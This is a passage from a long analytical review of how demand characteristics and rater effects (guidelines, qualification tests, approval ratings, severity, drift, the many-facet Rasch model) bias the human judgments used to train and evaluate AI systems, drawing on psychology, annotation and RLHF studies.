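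These results look more contradictory than they are, partly because the papers report different comparisons. De Quidt and colleagues compare people pushed up with people pushed down, while the other two teams compare each group with people who received no cue. Adding the upward and downward shifts puts them on the same footing:

| Study | Cue | Difference between groups pushed up and down, in standard deviations |
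|---|---|---|
| De Quidt and colleagues | States an expectation | 0.13 |
| Woodley and colleagues | States an expectation | 0.12 |
| De Quidt and colleagues | Asks for a favor | 0.60 |
| Winichakul and colleagues, Mechanical Turk | Asks for a favor | 0.23 |
| Winichakul and colleagues, Prolific | Asks for a favor | 0.20 |

The two teams found practically the same thing for stated expectations. Woodley and colleagues could not distinguish their shifts from zero, and by pooling the three experiments they ruled out shifts larger than 0.20 in either direction. The remaining range includes shifts about as large as the average that Coles and colleagues found. The two teams' results do differ for direct requests. Winichakul and colleagues suggest this may be because the people working on Mechanical Turk changed between 2016 and 2020, because the tasks differ, or because their own study had quality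 controls that the earlier team lacked.

### When a cue changes a conclusion

Researchers usually care about the difference between two conditions, and a demand effect that is equal in both cancels out. De Quidt and colleagues give the example of someone who would naturally give $4 whether or not the recipient knows about the choice. If this person infers that the researcher wants generosity in one version and selfishness in the other, and gives $5 and $0, the experiment shows a false difference of $5. If the person gave $5 both times, the experiment would correctly show no difference, even though both amounts would be $1 too high. Similarly, a cue distorts comparisons between chatbot responses if it favors warm ones, but not if it raises every score equally.

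Winichakul and colleagues tested the damaging case by making opposite requests in the two conditions they compared. Among the undergraduates, a one-for-one match raised the amount the food bank received from $8.92 to $17.54. When the researchers asked for lower donations with the match and higher ones without it, the match still added $6.20. None of the three expected effects disappeared or changed direction in any sample. However, in a test where earlier research had found no difference, opposite requests created a statistically significant one in both online samples. The shifts were small, but the large samples made them detectable. Comparing two equally good chatbot responses is similar, because there is no real difference in quality for a cue to overcome.

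Political scientists have found survey experiments similarly robust. According to Woodley and colleagues, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) repeated five well-known survey experiments and gave some respondents, chosen at random, a hint or an outright statement of the hypothesis. Neither changed the effects the experiments measured. In an experiment on racial bias in hiring, for example, some respondents read that the researchers expected applicants with typically white names to get more interviews.

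### Why some studies find effects and others do not

The strongest pattern is that asking participants for a favor affects their behavior more than telling them what the researchers expect. Knowing what researchers expect gives people little reason to provide it, particularly if they are anonymous and will never meet the researchers. Being asked for a favor gives them a reason, though Winichakul and colleagues found that this doesn't always work.

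Participants may also have motives that can lead them to act against the hypothesis. In *The Game Within the Game*, Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024) told 788 people that the researchers wanted to confirm either that violent video games were linked to aggression or that they were not. Participants then chose how long a blast of noise a supposed opponent would hear. Among those who thought the researchers wanted to find no link, people who played more violent games chose longer blasts (a correlation of 0.18). Among those who thought the researchers wanted to find a link, the correlation disappeared. The cue affected only habitual players, who apparently did not want to confirm an unflattering idea about themselves. A second study with 1,182 people found the same pattern in a personality questionnaire. Averaging over all participants would have made the cue's effect look weaker than it was for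 habitual players.

Setting may matter as well. Coles and colleagues found smaller effects online than in person, and most of the studies they combined tested students in person. The undergraduates in the more recent experiment responded little, but they took part remotely in sessions that imitated a laboratory, so their results can't establish whether setting matters.

Orne suspected that cues are most powerful when they convey a study's purpose without making it obvious. This idea remains hard to test. Most of the large experiments state the purpose outright. The flashing-images experiment and the political surveys included some subtler cues, which had no detectable effect either. But a subtle cue can be strong only if participants pick it up, and asking them whether they did is unreliable. In the 2008 study by Nichols and Maner, no participant admitted to knowing the hypothesis, even though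 they had heard it at the start.

*How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that the potential impact of experimenter demand is limited and that good design is normally enough to deal with it. That is a reasonable reading of the recent experiments, but it applies less clearly to workplaces, where employers have good reason to say what they want.

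### How paid annotation differs from these experiments

There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. McCambridge and colleagues screened 3,505 references and found only seven studies that met their criteria, one of which was an experiment. Two trials of advice on healthy eating found no sign that participants who had guessed the purpose reported different diets from those who had not, but McCambridge and colleagues judged the evidence too weak to support firm conclusions.

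Annotators also have more at stake than most volunteers. An annotator may hope for months of further work from the same client, and may know that someone is checking the answers. Woodley and colleagues paid everyone $15 an hour whatever they answered, and they acknowledge that social evaluation, money or moral pressure might have produced larger effects. The experiments included a mild version of this pressure. Woodley and colleagues accepted only people with approval ratings above 99% on earlier tasks, who had a reputation to protect. De Quidt and colleagues compared Mechanical Turk workers, who also depend on their ratings, with a less experienced panel representative of the US population, and the two groups responded almost equally to the cues. A general concern for one's rating therefore does not seem to make people respond much more strongly. But nobody in these studies had reason to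 think that a rating or a future contract depended on giving the answer the researcher hoped for.

The judgments in these experiments also differ from those annotators make. Most people already have views about generosity, animal suffering and their political allies, but few have a settled view about which of two competent explanations of a tax form is better. Woodley and colleagues note that neutral or ambiguous tasks may be more open to demand. An annotator may also lose nothing by changing an answer, whereas participants in the dictator game who complied with a request for generosity gave up real money. The evidence on whether financial stakes weaken the response to requests is mixed. When the task was to press keys for ten minutes, people who earned nothing for extra effort responded about 3.5 times as strongly to requests as people who earned a cent per 100 points. In other tasks, de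 Quidt and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the money was real or imaginary.

An experiment of this kind lasts minutes and involves only a few decisions, eight in the study by Winichakul and colleagues. Annotators may make thousands of choices under one set of instructions and receive corrections along the way. They have time both to learn what the client likes and to stop caring, and a short experiment cannot show which tendency is stronger.

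Finally, the experiments measure how far people depart from the answer they would naturally have given. De Quidt and colleagues point out that this departure is not always an error. A researcher who studies how pay affects effort may want to include workers' responses to what they think the employer wants, because workers respond that way in real workplaces. Departing from their natural answer is also not always an error for annotators in the extension role, whose job is to apply the company's standard.

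## How annotators respond to what they think is wanted

Paid annotators learn what a developer wants mostly from guidelines, worked examples, qualification tests, and seeing which of their answers the client accepts. They usually also know that their answers will train an AI system. Any of these cues can act as a demand characteristic, but the evidence that they change answers is much stronger for some than for others.

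| Cue | What an annotator may conclude | Most direct evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | These are the answers the client wants | Experiment on labeling hate speech; interviews |
| Worked examples | A good answer looks like this | Small experiment on writing questions |
| Qualification tests | The developer's own labels are correct | No direct evidence, only descriptions of the practice |
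| Approval ratings and rejected work | Disagreeing with the client costs money | Interviews and surveys |
| Knowledge that answers will train an AI | My choices affect how it will treat people | Experiments with a bargaining game |
| Demonstrations of the AI's abilities | This is how far anyone can trust it | Experiment with driving videos |

### Guidelines and worked examples

Guidelines change annotators' answers, as intended. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, annotators given detailed guidelines agreed with each other far more than annotators who gave their own opinions. Annotators can also treat guidelines as a cue for settling questions the guidelines don't cover. If a document has six pages on tone and one paragraph on accuracy, an annotator may conclude that the company cares most about tone, even if the writer gave tone more space only because it was harder to explain.

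Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), in *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, interviewed nine Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who explained their decisions as they labeled tweets for misogynistic hate speech. Most put the client's instructions above their own views. One said that clients were "not looking for my opinion". Another did not always agree with a client's definition of hate speech but followed it anyway. A third said he would use the client's definition if the instructions gave one, and his own if they didn't.

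Not all annotators deferred to what they thought was wanted. One man with more than four years on the platform believed that clients were paying for his experience, and said his standing there gave him some power to take his own view. One woman sometimes put her values first even though it got her into trouble.

Cues can also carry over from one client's tasks to another's. One worker said that past tasks had "conditioned" her to expect true hate speech to contain a call to violence, or at least something worse than political incorrectness. The next client would then receive labels based partly on a standard that is not in its instructions.

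Hettiachchi and colleagues also had 109 other workers label tweets and fill in personality questionnaires. Workers who cared more about acting on their moral principles agreed less with the researchers' expert labels (a correlation of -0.55 in the part of the study with detailed categories). The researchers suggest that accurate workers had to suppress their own values, but a simpler explanation is that the workers who cared more about their principles also called more tweets hateful. The experts had judged 90 of the 140 tweets not hateful, so anyone who used the label freely would have disagreed with them more often.

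Some limited evidence on worked examples comes from people who write questions rather than compare answers. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets of questions that test how well models understand language. The instructions for each dataset included sample questions. On average, 73% of the samples shared the most common phrasing pattern, as did about 61% of the questions that workers then wrote. In one dataset about the duration of events, all three samples began with "how long", as did 88% of the workers' questions.

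People often begin questions about duration with "how long" even without seeing samples. To check whether the samples mattered, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples. The "how long" pattern made up 38% of questions without samples and 68% with them. In the other task, which tests whether a reader can tell whom or what a passage refers to, "What is the name" rose from 8% without samples to 32% with them. Some of the repetition therefore came from the task, but the samples increased it considerably. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten participants, all specialists in language processing.

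This copying made models look better than they were. When the researchers trained models on the full datasets, a smaller model scored about 7% lower on test questions without the dominant pattern, and a larger one about 3% lower. A developer whose test and training questions were written from the same instructions would not notice the weakness.

The students may have started from the sample questions because that was easiest, rather than to please anyone. In preference work, a worked example in which a long answer beats a short one might similarly teach annotators to favor length, but Parmar and colleagues did not test this.

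### Qualification tests, approval ratings and rejected work

Many projects admit only annotators who agree with the developer on a set of practice items. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes one such test, given to 16 annotators who compared long research reports written by AI. Before starting, each had to match the researchers' agreed answers on at least 16 of 20 practice pairs and then pass a discussion with the lead annotator.

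Suppose an annotator's honest judgment matches the researchers' on 70% of such pairs. If the pairs are independent, the annotator has a 24% chance of matching 16 or more out of 20. The chance rises to 63% for an annotator who matches on 80% of pairs, and to 96% for one who matches on 90%. The test therefore mostly admits people who already judge as the researchers do. It also gives everyone else a reason to guess what the researchers think, because raising their match rate from 70% to 80% more than doubles their chance of getting the job.

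A screening test can select annotators who already agree with the developer's labels. It can also lead annotators to guess what the developer wants and change their answers to match. A developer could separate these effects by having applicants judge similar pairs before they know about the test and again after they pass it. If the same people's answers move toward the developer's labels, the test has changed how they answer, although they may also have learned to judge better.

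In this project, the instructions gave no fixed weights to the different qualities of a report, because the researchers wanted to see how people trade them off. But the practice answers reflected the researchers' own trade-offs. Annotators who weighed the qualities very differently were less likely to pass, so the test removed some of the variation the researchers hoped to record.

After the test, pay remains a source of cues. On Mechanical Turk, a client can reject work and refuse to pay for it. Denton and colleagues cite a 2015 survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work rejected or gone unpaid. A rejection also lowers the worker's approval rating, which other clients use to decide whom to admit, so one client's rejections can shut a worker out of many other clients' tasks. Hettiachchi and colleagues accepted only workers with more than 1,000 completed tasks and a rating above 95%.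 A worker with 955 of 1,000 tasks approved has a rating of 95.5%, and six rejections in a row would bring it below 95%.

Several of the interviewed workers said this affected how they judged. One called subjectivity "a big no-no" because many clients refuse payment on subjective grounds. Another said that people who ignore instructions risk rejection and get no more work from that client. These accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence about behavior. The interviews may have had demand characteristics of their own, because the nine workers were talking on video to a researcher who was paying them $15 and might have wanted to seem conscientious.

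A survey suggests that worry about approval ratings is common. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023) analyzed answers from about 150 workers, who reported great concern about these ratings and frustration at unexplained rejections. When asked what information would help with confusing questions, such as subjective ratings, 69% chose the purpose of the question and 35% chose the platform that would use the annotations.

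Workers may have a good reason to want to know the purpose of a task, since someone who knows that a label will train an AI tutor for children can judge what suits a child. But stating the purpose can also reveal the result the client hopes for, which may make it easier for workers to give the expected answer.

A short, ordinary set of instructions can combine several cues. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a 2025 study of the features that sway preference models, asked people on Prolific to judge AI responses, in part to measure how people react to structure, jargon, length and flattery. Participants read in the instructions that the research was about better evaluation of AI text, that they should pay close attention to content and formatting, and that the researchers could not accept careless submissions. These instructions might lead someone to give formatting more weight than usual, or to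 choose the response that is easier to defend in writing. Because everyone received the same instructions, the results can't show whether they had either effect.

### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

The best experimental evidence concerns people's knowledge that an AI will learn from their answers, a cue that is hard to remove from annotation. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this cue with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares, and if the other rejects, neither gets anything. People often reject offers of less than about 30% of the sum, although someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

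In the first experiment, 213 people on Prolific responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. The researchers counted offers of $3 or less as unfair. Half the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another participant. At the end, the researchers picked one round at random and paid each person 5% of their earnings from it. They also told everyone about a later session in which the bonus would rise to 15%.

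The researchers told 110 randomly chosen people that their choices would train an AI they would face in the later session. These participants saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about AI training on every round. The other 103 people saw neither and heard nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers than the control group, but accepted fair offers at about the same rate.

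These participants might have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would pay them more later. A second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who were told that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as the group who would face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected more of them than the control group did. They also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers, probably because some turned down offers of $4.

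The published test statistics imply that the gap in accepting unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, it was about 0.62 for people training an AI for themselves and 0.69 for people training one for others. These effects look large beside the average demand effect of 0.21 in psychology. But each person's score was an average of their responses to 12 unfair offers. Averaging removes much of the random variation in single answers, which makes a difference look larger in standard deviations.

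Rejecting an offer also cost people very little. An accepted offer of $3 paid 15 cents if the researchers happened to pick that round, or about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might have behaved differently with more money at stake. But most annotators give up nothing when they choose one response over another, so the low stakes do not make the result less relevant to preference data.

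Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, reported five experiments of this kind, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again became stricter about unfair offers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited people back and told them that no AI would learn from their choices this time. Those who had earlier trained an AI still rejected more unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues concluded that the new behavior had become a habit.

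### A wish to teach or a wish to please

Treiman and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that participants wanted to make AI fair. The group training an AI for strangers supports this, because its members gave up money with no direct gain to expect. But participants who heard that the study was about training AI, and got a reminder every round, may have inferred that the researchers hoped to see responsible training. Rejecting a stingy offer is also an easy way to look principled. The webcam, which the control group never saw, might also have made the other participants feel watched.

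The effect persisted when there was no longer an AI to teach, which suggests that people were not rejecting offers only to teach it. They may have formed a habit, as the researchers believe, or they may have assumed that the same researchers still wanted the same behavior. Kool suggested in an article from Washington University in St. Louis, *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without much thought about the future. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives.

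The model by de Quidt and colleagues, in which the wish to please (w) and the belief about what the researcher wants (b) shift an answer against some reluctance (c), helps to show what is missing. A wish to teach can enter it the same way:

a = a0 + (w × b + t × k) / c

Here a is how often the person rejects unfair offers, and a0 is how often they would naturally do so. The variable t is how much the person cares about the AI's future behavior, and k is how much they think their answers will influence it. Telling people that they are training an AI raises k, but may also raise b. Comparing one informed group with one uninformed group measures only the total shift, so an experiment has to change the two beliefs separately.

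| Change to the experiment | If people want to teach the AI | If people want to please the researcher | If people feel watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell trainers that the researchers expect them to accept more unfair offers | Rejections stay about the same | Rejections fall | Rejections stay about the same |
| Tell some trainers that their choices are all of the training data, and others that they are a thousandth of it | More rejections when the share is larger | Little difference | Little difference |
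| Show the webcam to the control group as well | Trainers still reject more | Trainers still reject more | The gap disappears |

All three motives could operate at once, and the results would then fall between these predictions. Treiman and colleagues also suggest varying the experiment by telling people how the AI will learn. Participants in their study did not know whether the AI would copy their sense of fairness, maximize its own earnings or do something else, so they had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

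The annotator's motive matters to a developer who wants to know what users like. An annotator might enjoy a flattering answer yet choose the plainer one. If they are trying to teach the AI not to flatter people, the choice reflects their sincere view of how it should behave but is a poor guide to which answer users would enjoy. If they are guessing what the company wants, the choice may reflect neither their own view nor what users would enjoy. The persistence result also suggests that telling experienced annotators a new batch is only for evaluation isn't enough to restore their ordinary judgment.

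The wish to teach the AI may be weaker in most comparisons of chatbot answers than in the ultimatum game, because most comparisons do not involve an obvious moral norm. It is probably stronger when the answers concern politics, self-harm or how to treat other people.

### Beliefs about what the AI can do

Annotators may also respond to what they believe about the AI's abilities, even when they don't know what the developer wants. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A person who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes should prefer the long one, even after watching a video of the car driving the cliff road without trouble.

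The researchers used simulated preferences to illustrate how an annotator's wrong belief about an agent can lower the agent's reward. Their simple agent had to cross a grid with dangerous squares. When it could move without error, it earned an average reward of 7.92 if the simulated annotator believed this, and 3.47 if the annotator believed it would move at random half the time. When it really did move at random half the time, it earned -7.36 if the annotator believed this, and -8.45 if the annotator assumed perfect control. But with an error rate of 10%, the agent did better when the annotator assumed perfect control (3.11) than when the annotator assumed the true rate (1.47).

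To see whether people respond to such beliefs, Dandekar and colleagues showed 259 participants videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first saw the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos. In each pair, the car drove the same route legally, once faster, with less room for error, and once more cautiously.

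People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta = 0.31) means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would be more cautious than one from the safe-drive group about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. But neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study therefore shows that opposite videos can lead to different answers, but not that either video changes what people would have said without it.

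The analysis also included only 138 of the 259 participants, after attention checks and steps to make the groups equal. To remove careless responses, the researchers counted only answers in which people were extremely confident. But if the videos affected participants' confidence, this filter could have changed which answers the researchers compared in each group.

Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about the car. After the videos, they asked participants which skills the car should learn, and the crash group's comments sounded less positive about its safety. But a crash video followed by a question about needed skills could suggest to participants that the researchers care about safety. The experiment can't separate the effect of that inference from the effect of a changed belief.

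The researchers recommend showing annotators typical examples of the current system's behavior, including its failures. They warn that choosing examples selectively could manipulate people into giving the preferences a developer wants. An annotator who has just seen a chatbot invent legal citations, for instance, might prefer a cautious answer to a confident one. This preference could be sensible if the chatbot still makes such errors, but it would mislead a developer who thinks the annotator judged only the two answers on the screen.

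### Testing cues in preference labeling

None of these experiments varied what people thought a developer wanted while they compared chatbot answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used more relevant material in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, annotating the same RLHF data several times to find out whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the annotators or the way the task is formulated. But a study of demand characteristics would also have to vary annotators' beliefs about which answers the developer wants.

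An experiment could easily test whether annotators favor the answers they think the client wants. Researchers could prepare pairs of equally accurate answers, one warm and one blunt, and randomly tell annotators that the client values warmth, that it values directness, or nothing about its tastes. Half of each group could also be told that future work depends on agreement with the client. Afterwards, the researchers would ask all the annotators what they thought the client wanted. The results would show whether annotators noticed the cue, whether they acted on it, and whether the prospect of more work strengthened the effect.

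If annotators who are told nothing about what the client values choose the warm answer half the time, an effect equal to the average in psychology studies would raise this to about 59% among those told that the client values warmth. Detecting that rise with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, would take about 480 independent choices in each group, and detecting a rise to 55% would take about 1,560. If each annotator judged many pairs, the study would need more choices, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

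### How laboratories choose and instruct annotators

OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project documented its methods unusually well. Ouyang and colleagues labeled some material themselves and compared applicants' answers with their own, looking for roughly 75% agreement both on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank responses. They also graded applicants' written answers to sensitive prompts and asked which kinds of sensitive content applicants felt able to recognize. Those they hired received detailed instructions and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The hiring test therefore favored applicants who agreed with the researchers, and those hired had regular opportunities to learn the researchers' views.

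The separate group of annotators had not taken the screening test but preferred InstructGPT about as strongly, so screening probably did not cause the main result. But the difference between the two models was large, and screening could matter more when two responses are close in quality. Ouyang and colleagues called for more research on how instructions and interface design affect the data.

Later projects have given annotators very different roles. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, used both consortium members and outside contractors as annotators. The contractors had to qualify on sample tasks, and then received training and continuous quality checks. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told them to follow their own opinions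 instead of an outside standard. These instructions still contained a cue, because they guided people to talk to the model about something related to their values. People who do so may judge the answers with those values more in mind than they would when asking for a recipe.

For many commercial models, outsiders can't see which approach the developer took. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers publish about their methods, found that Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models gave no specific information about screening or training annotators. Google said it considered gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity for some data projects, but not whether those projects included preference data. Otherwise, it referred readers to its general best practices.

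D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, examined OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onward, focusing on how the company selects and instructs its raters. They treated RLHF as partly survey research, because it collects and combines people's judgments, and partly content moderation, because it determines what a model may produce. By the standards of survey research, they found weaknesses in whether the questions measure the intended construct, which population the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. They concluded that current disclosures don't let outsiders adequately assess whose values a deployed model reflects.

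Academic reporting has improved more visibly. According to *Who Annotates in NLP?*, an assessment of language-processing research from 2018 to 2025, papers now report more about their annotators, but reporting remains uneven, especially in studies that evaluate models. An outside researcher looking for demand effects in a particular dataset would need the guidelines with their worked examples, the qualification test with its official answers, and the rules for rejecting work. The researcher could then repeat the labeling with one cue removed and see whether the preferences changed.

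## Differences between raters in severity, scale use and drift

Annotators who agree about what a developer wants can still score the same response differently, because people use rating scales differently. Some of these habits shift all of a person's scores by a similar amount and so don't affect which of two responses the person picks as better, but others do change that choice.

### Patterns in a rater's scores

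Suppose several raters score six chatbot answers from 1 to 7, and an ideal rater would give 2, 4, 6, 2, 4 and 6, in that order. These invented scores show how common rater effects would change the result:

| Rater effect | Scores in order | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 1, 3, 5, 1, 3, 5 | Scores are lower than the answers deserve |
| Leniency | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5, 7 | Scores are higher than the answers deserve |
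| Central tendency | 3, 4, 5, 3, 4, 5 | Scores crowd toward the middle of the scale |
| Restricted range | 5, 6, 7, 5, 6, 7 | Scores stay in one part of the scale, here the top |
| Inconsistency | 3, 3, 6, 1, 5, 6 | Equally good answers get different scores, in no pattern |
| Drift | 2, 4, 6, 1, 3, 5 | The rater's standards change, here becoming stricter |

Severity and leniency preserve the two-point gaps between weak, average and good answers. Central tendency and restricted range halve those gaps, so differences in quality look smaller than they are. The inconsistent rater's scores have the right average, 4, but the score for any one answer is unreliable. Drift makes the last three answers look worse than the first three, although the two groups are equally good.

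An analyst can seldom tell from raw scores alone why raters' scores differ. A rater who gives 1, 3 and 5 may be severe, or may have received worse answers than everyone else. Telling these apart requires other raters' scores for the same answers and a method that estimates answer quality and rater severity together.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Psychometricians often use the many-facet Rasch model for this, which Linacre published in 1989. A facet is anything that can influence a score, such as the response, the question or the rater. The model is

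log(P_k / P_(k-1)) = quality - item difficulty - rater severity - category threshold

P_k is the probability that a rater gives a response the score k, and P_(k-1) is the probability of the next lower score. The left side is therefore the log odds of the higher of two neighboring scores. It is 0 when the two are equally likely, and 1 when the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely. The left side and all four terms on the right are measured in logits.

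Quality is how good the response is on the construct. An item is one question on the rating form, such as "How accurate is this?", and its difficulty is how hard it is to score well on it. Rater severity is the rater's tendency to give low scores. The category threshold is how hard it is to get from score k-1 to k. Thresholds can differ within a scale, since going from "good" to "excellent" may be harder than going from "poor" to "fair".

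This example uses a scale from 1 to 3, a response of quality 1, an item of difficulty 0, and thresholds of -1 between scores 1 and 2 and 1 between scores 2 and 3. For a rater of severity 0, the log odds are 1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2 for scoring 2 rather than 1, and 1 - 0 - 0 - 1 = 0 for scoring 3 rather than 2. The probabilities of scores 1, 2 and 3 are therefore in the ratio 1 : 7.39 : 7.39, which gives the values in the top row.

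| Rater | Chance of a 1 | Chance of a 2 | Chance of a 3 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 2.40 |
| Severity 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |
| Severity -1 (lenient) | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.71 |
| Severity 0, thresholds at -2 and 2 | 4% | 71% | 26% | 2.22 |

One logit of severity lowers this response's score by 0.40 points, while one logit of leniency raises it by only 0.30, because the score cannot go above 3. The number of points a severe rater takes off therefore varies between responses, although examples often treat it as fixed for simplicity. The last row shows central tendency. This rater is no more severe than the one in the top row, but has thresholds farther apart and so gives far more middle scores.

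The basic model uses the same thresholds for every rater. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) gave each rater separate thresholds, so it could measure central tendency as well as severity. Thresholds should also rise from one score to the next. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a case where they did not. A hate speech survey offered five answers on whether a comment called for genocide, but the thresholds for human raters were badly calibrated, so the survey's designers reduced the answers to two.

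The model can estimate severity only if raters score some of the same responses. If one rater scores the first batch and another scores the second, low scores in the second batch could come from a severe rater or from bad responses. Adding a point to both the second rater's severity and the quality of every response in that batch would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Responses scored by both raters make it possible to separate severity from quality.

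Even with enough overlap, the standard model makes strong assumptions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) notes that it treats all raters as equally consistent and each rater's severity as constant, regardless of what they score or in what order. The paper's extended model lets a score depend on the quality of the previous item, and lets a rater's ability to tell good items from bad change gradually through learning or fatigue.

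### Why severity cancels in a comparison

When one rater compares two responses, the same severity applies to both. If the rater sees response A as having quality q_A - s and response B as having quality q_B - s, the difference is

(q_A - s) - (q_B - s) = q_A - q_B

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on this difference, so s does not affect the predicted choice. By contrast, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) observe in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that when a group of judges makes absolute judgments in exam marking, each judge's severity or leniency remains visible.

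Severity affects comparisons again when a developer builds them from separate scores by different people. Suppose response A has a quality of 4.0 and response B has a quality of 3.5. A strict rater subtracts 1 from every score, and a lenient rater adds 0.5. If the strict rater scores A and the lenient rater scores B, B wins by 4.0 to 3.0. If either rater scores both responses, A correctly wins by half a point.

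Random assignment turns the difference in severity into random error. If each response is equally likely to go to either rater, B outscores A in one case out of four, but over many scores A averages 3.75 and B averages 3.25. But if the strict rater always scores A's model and the lenient rater always scores B's, the error is systematic.

Translation research shows that the stability of system rankings depends on how translations are assigned to raters. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings from 13 professional translators, who marked errors in machine translations. The researchers then simulated smaller evaluations by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often one evaluation confirmed another's ranking of the systems. For English-to-German translation, rankings were about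 twice as stable when one rater judged every system's version of the same text as when translations were assigned without restriction.

Giving each rater an equal number of translations from every system, but of different texts, also helped, though generally less than using the same text. If each rater's severity were constant, equal numbers would have removed nearly all of its effect. Using the same text probably helps more because texts differ in difficulty and some raters are stricter about some kinds of text than others.

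### What does not cancel

Even when the same person judges both responses, severity can affect the choice if it varies by criterion. A fixed deduction for accuracy would cancel because both responses would lose the same amount, but raters usually deduct points for faults, and the two responses may have different ones. Suppose A contains an unsupported claim and B is awkwardly written. One rater deducts two points for the claim and one for the writing, so B wins. Another deducts one for the claim and two for the writing, so A wins. Both raters deduct three points in total, so an overall measure of severity would show no difference between them.

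Raters also differ in how large a difference they need to see before they stop calling two responses equal. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a statistical review, handles graded answers of this kind by adding threshold parameters. In one simple version, d is the real gap between the responses and t is the rater's threshold for a tie:

P(picks A) = 1/(1 + exp(-(d - t)))

P(picks B) = 1/(1 + exp(d + t))

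The remaining probability is that of a tie. With a gap of 0.5, a rater with a threshold of 0.2 picks A 57% of the time, B 33%, and neither 9%. A rater with a threshold of 1 picks A 38% of the time, B 18%, and neither 44%. If the developer discards the ties, A wins 63% of the first rater's remaining choices and 67% of the second rater's. The Bradley-Terry formula would convert these rates to gaps of 0.55 and 0.73, although both raters saw a gap of 0.5. The second rater also contributes far fewer choices to the dataset.

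Inconsistency does not cancel either. It can enter the Bradley-Terry formula as a multiplier a on the gap between the responses:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-a × (r_A - r_B)))

When the gap is 1, a rater with a = 1 prefers A 73% of the time. A careless rater with a = 0.3 prefers A only 57% of the time, as often as the first rater would if the gap were 0.3. The careless rater still picks the better response more often than not, but the lower rate makes the gap look smaller than it is.

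Changing standards cause two problems. A rater who becomes stricter between January and March will still make the same choice between two responses shown side by side, but if scores from the two months are compared, the later response is at a disadvantage. With the qualities above, A would lose by 3.5 to 3.0 if the rater scored B in January and then scored A after becoming one point stricter. If the rater comes to care more about brevity and less about detail, direct choices will change too.

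### Human reviewers of an AI interviewer

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, documented several of these problems in one company's evaluations. They studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, three human reviewers watched 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, roughly one batch every two weeks. They completed a checklist covering nine areas, including delays before the agent spoke, the structure of the conversation and frozen video. The overall index was the average of the nine results.

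The batch a recording came from explained 1.4% of the variation in the index. Adding the reviewer raised this to 16.2%. Batch captures only changes in the average interview from one fortnight to the next, so the comparison does not mean that reviewers mattered more than the quality of the interviews. The unexplained variation, more than four fifths of the total, includes real differences between interviews in the same batch. But for a company trying to find out whether its agent was improving, differences between reviewers explained much more of the variation than the change between batches that it wanted to detect.

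Two reviewers did nearly all the scoring. Reviewer A scored recordings in every batch, and reviewer B joined in late May and then scored about half. On recordings from the same batches, B's index scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's.

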